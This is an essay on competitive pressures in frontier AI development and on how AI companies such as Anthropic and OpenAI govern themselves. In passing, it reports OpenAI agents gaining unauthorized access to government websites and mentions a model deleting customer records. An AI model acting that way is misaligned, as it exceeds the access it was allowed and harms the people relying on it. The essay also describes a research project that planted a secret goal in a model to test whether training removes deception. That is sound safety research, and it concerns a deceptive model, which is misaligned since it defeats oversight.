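Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each normally sees what the other is doing. If one abandons restraint, the other can respond, which makes abandoning it less tempting. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so restraint is harder to sustain.

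The difference comes mainly from whether teams can respond to each other. Information about a close rival is dangerous when a team makes one decisive choice about safety, but it can support cooperation when teams interact repeatedly. Fudenberg and Koh's version seems closer to the present AI industry, where companies release models repeatedly. Their version also makes the secret internal use of models more worrying, because a company's internal models may be more advanced than its public products.

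### When an accident would hurt everyone

If a disaster would ruin every company, even selfish executives have a reason to avoid it. Fudenberg and Koh show that this can be enough to slow a race. In their model of two firms, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing no longer makes sense for either firm, but a pattern of restraint does, in which the leading firm may advance to a chosen point and then pause until safety or its rival catches up. If the risk is between these levels, both racing and restraint can sustain themselves, so each firm does whatever it expects the other to do.

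Firms in this model can sustain restraint without any ethical motive, which counts against the idea that competition always defeats caution. Fudenberg and Koh add that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the losses to the rest of society. Sincere concern for others might therefore matter most at intermediate levels of risk, where self-interest alone doesn't determine the outcome.

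*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues the opposite, that a shared catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to race. If a rival will build the dangerous system anyway, and the result would be equally disastrous for both, a company that waits gives up its chance of winning without becoming any safer. Much depends on whether a company's speed adds to the danger or only determines who causes it. It is more plausible that speed only determines who causes the danger when a rival is almost level and won't slow down whatever happens. Speed more plausibly adds to the danger when the leader is pushing the frontier forward, or when its pause would let the follower slow down.

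In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three companies as they advance from AI that automates the work of machine learning engineers to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company could lose everything in a catastrophe, but when it chooses its speed, it considers only the risk to itself, not to the other two. In the model, the companies make this advance in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months if a rule set the same pace for all three to maximise their joint payoff.

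When only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals also slow down, but by less, so the industry gets part of the reduction in risk. This suggests that one company's restraint has a limited benefit. The figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from another group's worked example, then sets the strength of the rivalry so that companies choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how strong rivalry would have to be to explain such a fast race, but it is not independent evidence that rivalry is that strong.

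Smaller accidents, such as a model deleting a customer's records, may restrain companies more effectively if the careless company pays for them. But if the public responds by distrusting all AI products, careful companies bear some of the cost too, and the careless one has less reason to change.

### What customers will pay for

Competition can favour caution when customers want it. A bank may pay more for a model that rarely invents figures, so a company that rushes out an unreliable one will lose business. Dewatripont and Tirole find that if prices are fixed and customers prefer ethical suppliers, more competition improves conduct. Amodei's hope that a responsible company can get its rivals to copy it depends partly on customers like these.

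Reliability mostly protects the buyer, but the worst risks from frontier models fall on other people. A bank that buys a model gains nothing directly from a safeguard that stops a stranger from making a poison. If the safeguard also blocks harmless requests, some customers would prefer a model without it. Customers may also miss a danger because the company has hidden it or because they can't judge the tests. So the argument that careful companies fall behind competitors is stronger for rare harms to outsiders than for everyday faults.

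### Who stays and who leaves

Competition can also make an industry less cautious over several years by changing who makes the decisions, even if no individual becomes less ethical. Investors may give more money to companies that move fast, which then hire more people and set the pace for everyone else. Inside a company, staff who object to a launch may leave or lose promotions to colleagues who didn't object.

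This filtering argument holds only if people or companies differ in how cautious they are, caution reduces their chances of staying or growing, and newcomers don't make up the loss. Suppose half of a company's staff are especially cautious, and each year 20% of them leave but only 10% of the rest do. If the company replaces everyone who leaves from a pool that is half cautious, the cautious share levels off at one third. It falls towards zero only if the company stops hiring cautious people. These numbers are invented, but they show that filtering can leave a large cautious minority. The effect on launches would still be serious if that minority never reached the jobs where launch dates are decided.

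Competition filters out practices that reduce profits, whether or not they are good. Dewatripont and Tirole note the economist Gary Becker's argument that competition drives out employers who pay extra to indulge their prejudices. But forms of caution that barely reduce profits may survive. A company could do a lot of sincere safety research with little threat to its position, as long as the research used a small share of its computing power and never delayed a launch.

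In a bleaker version of the argument, good values are themselves a handicap. In *Can Goodness Compete?*, a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of competition. In one, everybody would prefer to stop a wasteful race, and all could gain from an agreement. In the other, some competitors have an advantage because they value growth for its own sake or don't stop to reflect, and they don't want a deal. His subject is the very long-term future, but the distinction is useful now. If the heads of AI companies mean it when they say they would slow down together, competition is keeping them in the race but has not yet eliminated their caution. If the industry came to select leaders who liked the race, an agreement would be much harder to reach.

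The evidence for filtering at today's companies is suggestive at best. Ethics Unwrapped, a business ethics programme at the University of Texas, reported in early 2025 that nearly half of OpenAI's safety staff had left. Such departures are consistent with filtering, but people leave jobs for many reasons, and some cautious employees move to another frontier company.

### Whether somebody else will do the work

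For an individual developer, the most discouraging argument is that refusing to train a model achieves nothing, because her company will find someone else who will. The same reasoning can make joining the race seem harmless. According to Ethics Unwrapped, Elon Musk has said that if someone is going to build a very powerful AI anyway, he might as well try to be the first.

80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) illustrates replaceability with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had not taken the job, another surgeon would probably have saved many of the same patients, so she makes less difference than she appears to. The careers charity once promoted this argument but came to regret how people used it. The argument shows only that someone's true effect is smaller than it looks, and a harm half as large as it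 appears can still be great.

Refusing a job changes nothing only if the company quickly finds a replacement who is as good and makes the same choices. 80,000 Hours points out that employers often struggle to fill skilled jobs, and that the person they hire first is often much better than the next candidate. Hiring a replacement also takes that person away from other work. Kuhn observes in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that some firms hire every qualified person they can find. When someone turns down a job at such a firm, the firm has one fewer employee.

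These objections are strongest for the few people who know how to run a large training project or who understand a particular safeguard. If replacing one of them takes two months, her refusal could matter a great deal in an industry where leads last only a few months. The objections are weaker for routine engineering, which many people can do. AI may weaken them further, because if models take over more of the research, a company may not need to replace an engineer who refuses.

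The argument also assumes that only the final outcome matters, which most non-consequentialist moral theories reject. 80,000 Hours says it would be wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman were about to shoot them anyway. A developer who acts out of respect for patients can therefore refuse to train a model on records they never agreed to share, even if a colleague will do it the next day.

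## The case for a conscientious company among the leaders

If somebody else will build powerful AI anyway, a conscientious person might decide to help build it more carefully. Anthropic's founders reasoned in much this way. All seven had worked at OpenAI, often in senior jobs, before they started Anthropic in 2021, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. In their argument, one conscientious company could change the whole industry even if its rivals lack good motives, as long as those rivals have commercial reasons to copy it.

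### Why people who fear AI build it

Amodei thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on what developers do, and isn't fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. For example, whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on which safeguards the developer added and how well it tested them. Many organisations can now build powerful AI, so if a careful company stays out, less careful ones may make more of these choices. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

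Anthropic's founders also believed they had to build advanced models to study their dangers. Vox describes a 2023 project in which the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wanted to give a version of Claude the secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, then see whether standard training would remove the deception. A weak model might not deceive well enough for the test to be useful. The need for such tests is a good reason to give safety researchers access to strong models, but a weaker reason for their employer to sell the strongest one.

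The premise that somebody will build powerful AI anyway is much more plausible now that several American and Chinese developers are close competitors, but some of the founders who rely on it helped to make it true. Several of them, including Amodei, helped to create GPT-3 at OpenAI, and that model encouraged other companies to build large language models.

Another reason Amodei gives for not stopping is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The value of that promise depends on whether people who have devoted their careers to building AI would ever conclude that it can't be done safely.

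### How an example might spread

Amodei calls his strategy the race to the top. He claims that a responsible company can get its rivals to copy its safety practices by using them to win staff, customers and influence. The simplest way to spread such practices is to publish them, as Anthropic does with safety research that any rival can use for free. A method that makes a model both safer and more useful will probably spread this way whatever anyone's motives are, but companies will need another reason to adopt methods that slow them down.

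Amodei describes recruitment in the most detail. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done this, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in X.

This could well work, because companies compete hard for the few people who can train frontier models. A rival that doesn't care about X may still adopt it after losing enough researchers. But Amodei names no practice or rival in this account, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Recruits may also exaggerate the importance of X when their new chief executive has just asked them to mention it. And a rival can satisfy most candidates with visible and fairly easy practices, such as publishing a detailed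 risk report, without postponing a launch.

Staff can respond to another company's example without changing jobs. In February 2026, while the US Department of War was pressuring AI companies, employees of Google and OpenAI wrote an open letter supporting Anthropic (partly reproduced on Reece's blog, 2026). They wrote that the department was trying to divide the companies by making each one fear that the other would give in, and that this would fail if they knew where the others stood. Anthropic had evidently won sympathy among its competitors' staff, although that doesn't commit their employers to anything.

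Amodei says only that a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers. Customers can also push a company the other way. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, gives an example from Anthropic, where he worked until about August 2026. The company had decided to drop zero data retention, an arrangement under which it doesn't store what customers send to its models, but then reversed the decision. Zarkesh counts the reversal as a safety policy abandoned because of competition. Stored conversations can help a company find people who are misusing its models, but a bank may well prefer a supplier that doesn't keep them.

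The press can put pressure on companies that lag behind on safety, because an executive whose rival has just won praise for a safety measure will face questions about her own company. But reporters can praise a measure that nobody outside the company can check. Anthropic's six-week training delay made headlines, yet Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. A competitor could get similar coverage by announcing a delay that it never carries out.

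Unlike the other channels, lawmakers can compel a company that would never copy anyone. A leading company can help by showing that a proposed rule is workable and by backing it politically. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, when supporting regulation was politically dangerous for the company, and that it argued for a stronger law than the one that passed. Mowshowitz, a commentator also known as thezvi, writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase* and often criticises Anthropic.

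The same influence could produce weak rules. In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, explained that policymakers had wanted to see the company's existing proposals written as a bill. Mowshowitz thought the draft would override so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

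David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had made a harsher charge a year earlier, that Anthropic was scaring people to get regulation that suited it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that the company's leaders were sincere. He is probably right, but people who sincerely think their own company's practices are the responsible ones will still want a law that resembles those practices.

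### What rivals have copied

Safety frameworks are the best-known practice that may have spread by example. Anthropic introduced its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

The order of events fits imitation but doesn't prove it. Governments wanted such policies too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised to publish them. Anthropic may have shown governments what to ask for, or its rivals may already have been moving toward such policies.

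In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its framework by removing earlier commitments to pause development under certain conditions, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*. Those commitments were the part of the framework that would have required the largest sacrifice from the company. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Rivals that copied a leader in publishing frameworks could also copy it in loosening them.

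The evidence of imitation is more direct for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to using them without waiting for other companies, and Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, a White House accord with the leading companies recommended similar steps.

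Even here, OpenAI had other reasons to act. Its agents had recently gained unauthorized access to government websites, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, and a company in that position has a lot to gain from inviting outside evaluators in. It is also easier to copy the promise of access than to grant it, because an evaluator with an employee's access can see trade secrets.

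*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique on the forum LessWrong, calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but concedes that it has probably made some competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but critics have little reason to exaggerate the benefit.

### When staying ahead becomes a duty

Zarkesh objects to the strategy but doesn't doubt anyone's sincerity. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led an internal research infrastructure team. In his letter, dated 26 November 2026 and updated on 1 December, he describes Amodei as driven by immense care for the world and says that Anthropic selects for altruistic staff, and he thinks this is part of the problem.

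If you believe your company is more likely than its rivals to do good with powerful AI, you have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead. A safety measure that might let a rival overtake it then seems to have a moral downside as well as a financial cost. Zarkesh was disturbed by how hard it seemed to be to justify any decision that risked Anthropic falling behind.

He thinks this explains how the company's strategy changed. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do any research on making models more capable. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Later it came to welcome progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

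The case for staying ahead also depends on rivals being worse. Zarkesh argues that if Anthropic thought better of its competitors, it would struggle to defend its own acceleration as a safety measure. The company therefore has a reason to keep thinking badly of them. He describes the same pressure on individuals, including himself. People who have built their identity around doing good find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and a kinder view of OpenAI makes that possibility harder to dismiss.

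Good motives can make a company less willing to slow down. A company that wants only money has no need to believe that its competitors are wicked, and it will agree to slow down when that is more profitable. A company that believes it is protecting the world may refuse the same agreement because it doesn't trust its rival to use the time well. If the rival is equally sincere and suspicious, both speed up, each believing that this protects the world. Armstrong and colleagues call this suspicion "enmity" in their race model.

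Unselfish motives may have led people to start competing AI companies more than once. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to control powerful AI. Amodei and his co-founders then left OpenAI and started Anthropic because they thought OpenAI took safety too lightly, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*.

OpenAI's disclosure of 22 November 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge a rival's good faith. The company published figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and suggested that the industry could base shared limits on this measure. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", because AI companies guard such figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. According to IT之家, Zarkesh complained that Amodei's essay gave the disclosure a single sentence. Zarkesh adds that it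 is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you hoped to influence.

But a reader at Anthropic would have had reasons to be suspicious. Zarkesh himself says that OpenAI may expect a limit based on perplexity to favour it. Webtekno reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from some newer techniques. The figures also come from tests on OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Zarkesh grants that Anthropic has historical reasons for distrust, so its suspicion wouldn't necessarily be motivated reasoning.

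Ordinary commercial pressure could also explain the drift he describes, since Anthropic's revenue, commitments to suppliers and staff shareholdings all grew while its strategy changed. One former employee's impressions can't establish which explanation is right, especially as he says he saw his own biases clearly only after he left. His claim that rivals have come to share many of Anthropic's worries has better support. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Pachocki considered racing towards recursive self-improvement risky, and favoured both a voluntary slowdown and binding rules. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to Faisal.

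### Whether the leader speeds up everyone else

Even if rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, they may copy its pace first. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic makes very good models and that this is not entirely good. A company that loses customers to a better model will usually try to build a better one itself. Zarkesh says Anthropic has put this pressure on OpenAI and Google. He also says it has helped Chinese developers, who can train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation.

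Anthropic's example may also make building AI seem more acceptable. Albergotti quotes the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who believes the company's staff are genuinely worried but thinks that a worried company building AI "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Nobody has shown how many researchers or investors reason this way.

Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that the leading company can pull others up more forcefully in a race to the top, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years and has made mistakes. He denies that the strategy means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. CA23 thinks Anthropic is doing nearly that by racing to build the most capable AI it believes it can control and then spending its lead on safety research. Judging by Anthropic's current performance, CA23 expects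 that lead to be less than a month.

The case depends heavily on how much more influence a company gains by being first instead of second. After the White House accord, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the remark in a list of complaints about the company. Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled the comment better, but that the forces behind the race to the top are far more effective at the frontier. In his November essay, he says the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

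The history of safety frameworks supports the more modest claim. When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was generally ahead of Claude, and OpenAI published its own framework within three months. This suggests that a company near the front can set an example without advancing the frontier itself, which is what Zarkesh says Anthropic once meant to do, though one case can't show that second place is always enough.

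In his reply to Calvin, Amodei also lists decisions that he says cost Anthropic a lot and made AI safer, and he argues that they far outweigh Calvin's complaints. He considers some of what Calvin objects to, such as buying huge amounts of computing power, ordinary business for a company with Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic into several of the decisions.

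Defenders can add that OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers would carry on if Anthropic closed tomorrow. This is a good reply to anyone who wants the company to close now, but it doesn't show that pushing the frontier has been worthwhile. A call for limits on every company, Anthropic included, doesn't fully answer Zarkesh either. He thinks the hard part will come when a specific limit would make Anthropic lose its position, because people there will be able to find reasonable objections to almost any proposal.

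Much of this debate stems from disagreement about how great the danger is. Mowshowitz says Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks careful work by people who care about safety can solve the main problems. On that view, spreading its practices could be worth somewhat faster AI development. If the problems go well beyond what those practices can handle, the whole industry will reach the same inadequate standard sooner.

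### How to tell whether it works

Researchers could test the claim about imitation by recording when each company adopted a practice and what it did afterward. If recruitment drives the copying, companies that compete with Anthropic for the same researchers should change sooner than those that hire elsewhere. Practices that recruits mention should also spread faster than equally easy ones that recruits don't mention. The most useful cases would be practices that slow a company down, because rivals might have adopted convenient ones without an example to follow. Researchers could also check whether rivals loosened their commitments after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

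The other test is whether the leader holds back when it could lose the lead by doing so. Restraint by a company far ahead shows little, since it can wait and still be first. Better evidence would be a delay after the leader finds a fault in its model, when a rival is about to release a comparable one and no law or customer is forcing the leader to wait. To make such a delay verifiable, a company could announce beforehand which test results would stop a release and let an embedded evaluator confirm the original release date. A similar check could address Zarkesh's worry about distrust. Before a rival discloses anything, the company could write down what it would accept as a sign of good faith, so that its staff couldn't raise the standard afterwards.

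## The case for changing how the company is governed

A company can write down in advance which test results would stop a release, but the promise means little unless somebody can enforce it once breaking it becomes profitable. People who want to change how AI companies are governed start from this problem. Most of them accept that many developers mean well, but argue that good motives last only when the company gives those developers authority, money and protection.

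Suppose a tester finds that a new model can plan a cyberattack. A company can support her by requiring her signature for the launch, giving her team control of enough computing power to check the result, and ensuring that nobody can sack her for reporting it. If she lacks this authority, money and protection, the company is relying on her courage. These measures apply only within one company, so even if it is well governed, its rivals may still be reckless.

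OpenAI and Anthropic have between them tried most of the mechanisms that reformers propose.

| Mechanism | Who holds the power | What triggers it | What it can stop | How it can come undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit's directors | Their own judgement | Any plan, by replacing the company's leaders | Staff and investors threaten to leave, or the company restructures |
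| Public benefit corporation | The company's directors | Any board decision | Nothing by itself, but directors may choose caution | Shareholders vote to drop the status |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees who own no shares | Their own judgement | Nothing directly, but they can replace directors | Founders and employees overrule the trust |
| Safety framework | Executives and the board | Test results | Training or release | The board rewrites it |
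| Board safety committee | A few directors | A report from staff | A release, if the committee has that power | The board changes its members or powers |
| Internal ethics or safety team | Managers | A worrying finding | Usually nothing without an executive's support | Executives cut its budget or disband it |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors | Anything they see at work | Nothing directly, but they can inform others | The company ends their access |

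### When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the nonprofit's directors had no fiduciary duty to increase shareholders' profits, and Altman himself had helped design this structure. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the company's main investor, offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter saying they might leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The dismissal threatened the value of the equity many of them held in the company, which was worth more than $80 billion. Altman returned four days after his dismissal,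 and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

A law firm reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI and found that trust between him and the board had broken down. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the directors had not acted over product safety or the pace of development. The common description of the crisis as money defeating safety therefore goes further than the evidence, and we can't infer from the crisis whether that board would have stopped a dangerous release.

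The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the company would have been nearly worthless without its staff, who had somewhere else to go. Equity gave employees a reason to sign the letter, as did loyalty to Altman, fear for the company's survival and the board's failure to explain itself. Nobody has established how much each motive mattered, and an employee with no shares might well have signed too. A board that wants to overrule a popular chief executive probably needs to prepare its reasons and win some support among senior staff first.

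In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its nonprofit would give up control of the business. It dropped the plan to end nonprofit control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. When OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, the business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

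The two attorneys general also secured a condition that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. A committee of the foundation can also require OpenAI to halt a release. Because OpenAI agreed to these terms with two state governments, it can't drop them as easily as it could change its own policies. However, the foundation and the company began with almost the same directors, so using the foundation's power to replace the company's board would mostly have meant directors replacing themselves. The foundation's charitable work also depends on the value of its shares in the company, which gives even unselfish directors a reason to dislike an expensive delay.

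### What a public benefit corporation can and can't do

Directors of an ordinary company usually have to defend a costly safety measure as good for shareholders in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic have another defence. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by the company's outside lawyers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the directors may weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, along with shareholders' returns and the stated mission. If they delay a model because it might help someone make a poison, they don't have to show that the delay will eventually benefit shareholders.

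They don't have to delay it, though. Delaware law gives directors wide discretion over how to balance these aims, and only shareholders can sue them for balancing badly, so a stranger harmed by the model can't sue on this ground. Anthropic concedes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form permits directors to weigh public interests but doesn't make them directly accountable to the public. This admission is credible because the company has good reason to praise its own legal form.

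The form may make caution easier to defend to investors who knew about it when they bought their shares. Anthropic warned them that pursuing its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that it also warned that its structure could lead to decisions against its financial interests, even in the long term. An investor who read these warnings will find it harder to claim later that a delay broke a promise.

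Investors could in principle pay less for the shares because of the risk, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some might. According to DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told reporters that the investment managers who called him before the listing asked few questions about governance. He expected the company to choose safety over money and thought this might turn some investors away. The managers may have judged the structure harmless, or they may have been too interested in growth to look closely. They had little past experience to guide them, because the listing was set to make Anthropic about 30 times as valuable as the next most valuable public benefit corporation on the stock market.

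### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, in 2023 because it thought its legal form alone was too weak. The trustees' power comes from a single special share, Class T, which pays nothing and carries no vote on most matters but lets them elect directors and remove the ones they chose. Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI.

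During OpenAI's crisis, worried investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, TIME reports. A spokesperson explained that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a repeat was possible. The limit the spokesperson described also means that the trustees can't stop the chief executive at short notice by dismissing him.

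Suppose the trustees learn on Monday that Anthropic will release a model on Friday, and they think it is dangerous. They can advise the company to wait. If it refuses, they can try to persuade the directors and, failing that, replace the ones they chose. The new directors could then outvote the others to delay the launch or dismiss the chief executive. All this is unlikely to happen by Friday, so the trust is better suited to changing the company's direction over months than to stopping a particular release. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), in the Swiss magazine Bilanz, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. But accounts of the prospectus mention only its power over board seats and an advisory role, so any veto probably works through the directors.

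Even the trust's control of the board is less secure than it appears. The trust chooses four of the seven directors, but Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied the arrangement, told reporters that a board committee controlled by the founders can help overrule one of those choices. If the founders blocked that choice, the trust would have freely chosen only three directors. Fried said recent changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing the company's governance, DT Next reports.

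The trust has also had a majority for only a short time. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, tried to reconstruct its history from public announcements and found that Anthropic first claimed a majority of trust-appointed directors in April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Another director, Jay Kreps, stepped down a month later. By Kingston's count this left three trust appointees on a board of six, but he couldn't be certain which directors the trust had appointed, and outsiders can't rely much on a safeguard if they can't tell whether it is in force.

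The trust can itself be overruled. Stein-Perlman, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained before the listing that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. The prospectus later disclosed some of them. thezvi reads it to mean that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders get special Class E shares for such votes, allotted almost entirely based on how much stock they have pledged to charity.

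This is an unusual attempt to give power to people with ethical motives. It would help against outside investors who wanted to abolish the trust so the company could move faster. Google and Amazon, for example, hold shares that generally have no vote. It would help much less if insiders believed that Anthropic must stay ahead for the world's sake, the danger Zarkesh describes. Staff who have pledged the most to charity may believe this most strongly.

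Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that the seven founders' joint company, Founder LLC, holds a majority of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and that any four founders can decide how it casts them. Amodei can therefore lose a vote to his co-founders, unlike a chief executive who controls a company alone. But all seven have large fortunes in the company's stock. Financial Express puts Amodei's holding at about 245 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave him about $4 billion.

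The trustees' knowledge matters too, because only their own judgement prompts them to act. In 2026, Kingston found three trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a foreign policy expert; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Earlier trustees included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Kingston worried that the trust no longer had much expertise in the danger of people losing control of AI, and thezvi calls it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Some of this worry may be overdone, since trustees can ask specialists for advice, and a former central banker has probably had more practice at resisting pressure than most researchers. But the trustees may be slow to notice a technical problem that nobody at the company brings to them.

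Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules, including the usual requirement that an independent committee nominate directors. This effect is almost the opposite of the trust's purpose. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

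The founders' voting share is supposed to end eventually. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, the company takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic: Who controls the votes after he enters the stock exchange?*. The trust would then keep its board seats, and ordinary shareholders would elect the other directors. Directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. These rules guard against a future buyer with worse motives, but they do little about a misjudgement by the present founders.

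### The promise to pause

A safety framework is meant to set out when a company should hold a model back, before anyone has a launch to defend. Under Anthropic's original policy of September 2023, if tests showed that a model could, for example, give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the company had to put stronger safeguards in place before it went further. If it couldn't do that in time, it would pause. An employee who wanted a delay could then point to the policy instead of making the whole case herself.

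But Anthropic tested its own models, interpreted the results and could rewrite the policy. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause whenever adequate safeguards were missing. Instead, it would consider a delay if it judged that it was leading AI development and the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular reports on its models' risks and a public roadmap of safety goals, and it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

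Anthropic's reasons were that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had not followed with rules for all developers, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said in an interview at the time that stopping training wouldn't help anyone if competitors carried on. The company also argued that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

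Chris Painter of METR found the change understandable but worrying. He thought it suggested methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also feared that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Staff can at least see when they have reached a fixed limit, but if they judge overall risk instead, each new model may look only slightly worse than the last.

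Kaplan's argument is strongest when several rivals are close behind and none would slow down. It is weaker with only one serious rival, because a leader's commitment to safety can then make a disaster less likely even if the leader loses the race, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. But this requires a commitment that the leader cannot withdraw, and Anthropic could withdraw its promise.

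The new condition also leaves a lot to the company's discretion. Leads in this industry are short, so Anthropic could usually find a reason to think it wasn't far enough ahead to wait. Anthropic can still pause without a promise to do so, and it announced a training delay nine months after removing the promise. But staff can no longer invoke that promise against executives who don't want to wait.

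The change only partly tested the trust. Anthropic's policy required the board to consult the trust before amending the policy, but the April announcement suggests that the trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the board. A better test will come if executives want to weaken another costly promise while the trustees have their full powers.

### Committees and safety teams

A board safety committee could enforce a framework more independently than the executives who want to launch. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company addresses safety concerns. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of its filing were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard. Directors on such a committee can question a launch without endangering their main careers. Narasimhan also has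 relevant experience, since drug companies regularly decide whether evidence of harm should delay a product.

A board committee with the power to stop a release depends on staff to be honest, because directors are part-time and know mostly what staff tell them. If a safety team describes a failed test as a minor limitation, the committee will have no reason to use its power. The committee also depends on the tolerance of the other directors, because the board can normally change the committee's membership.

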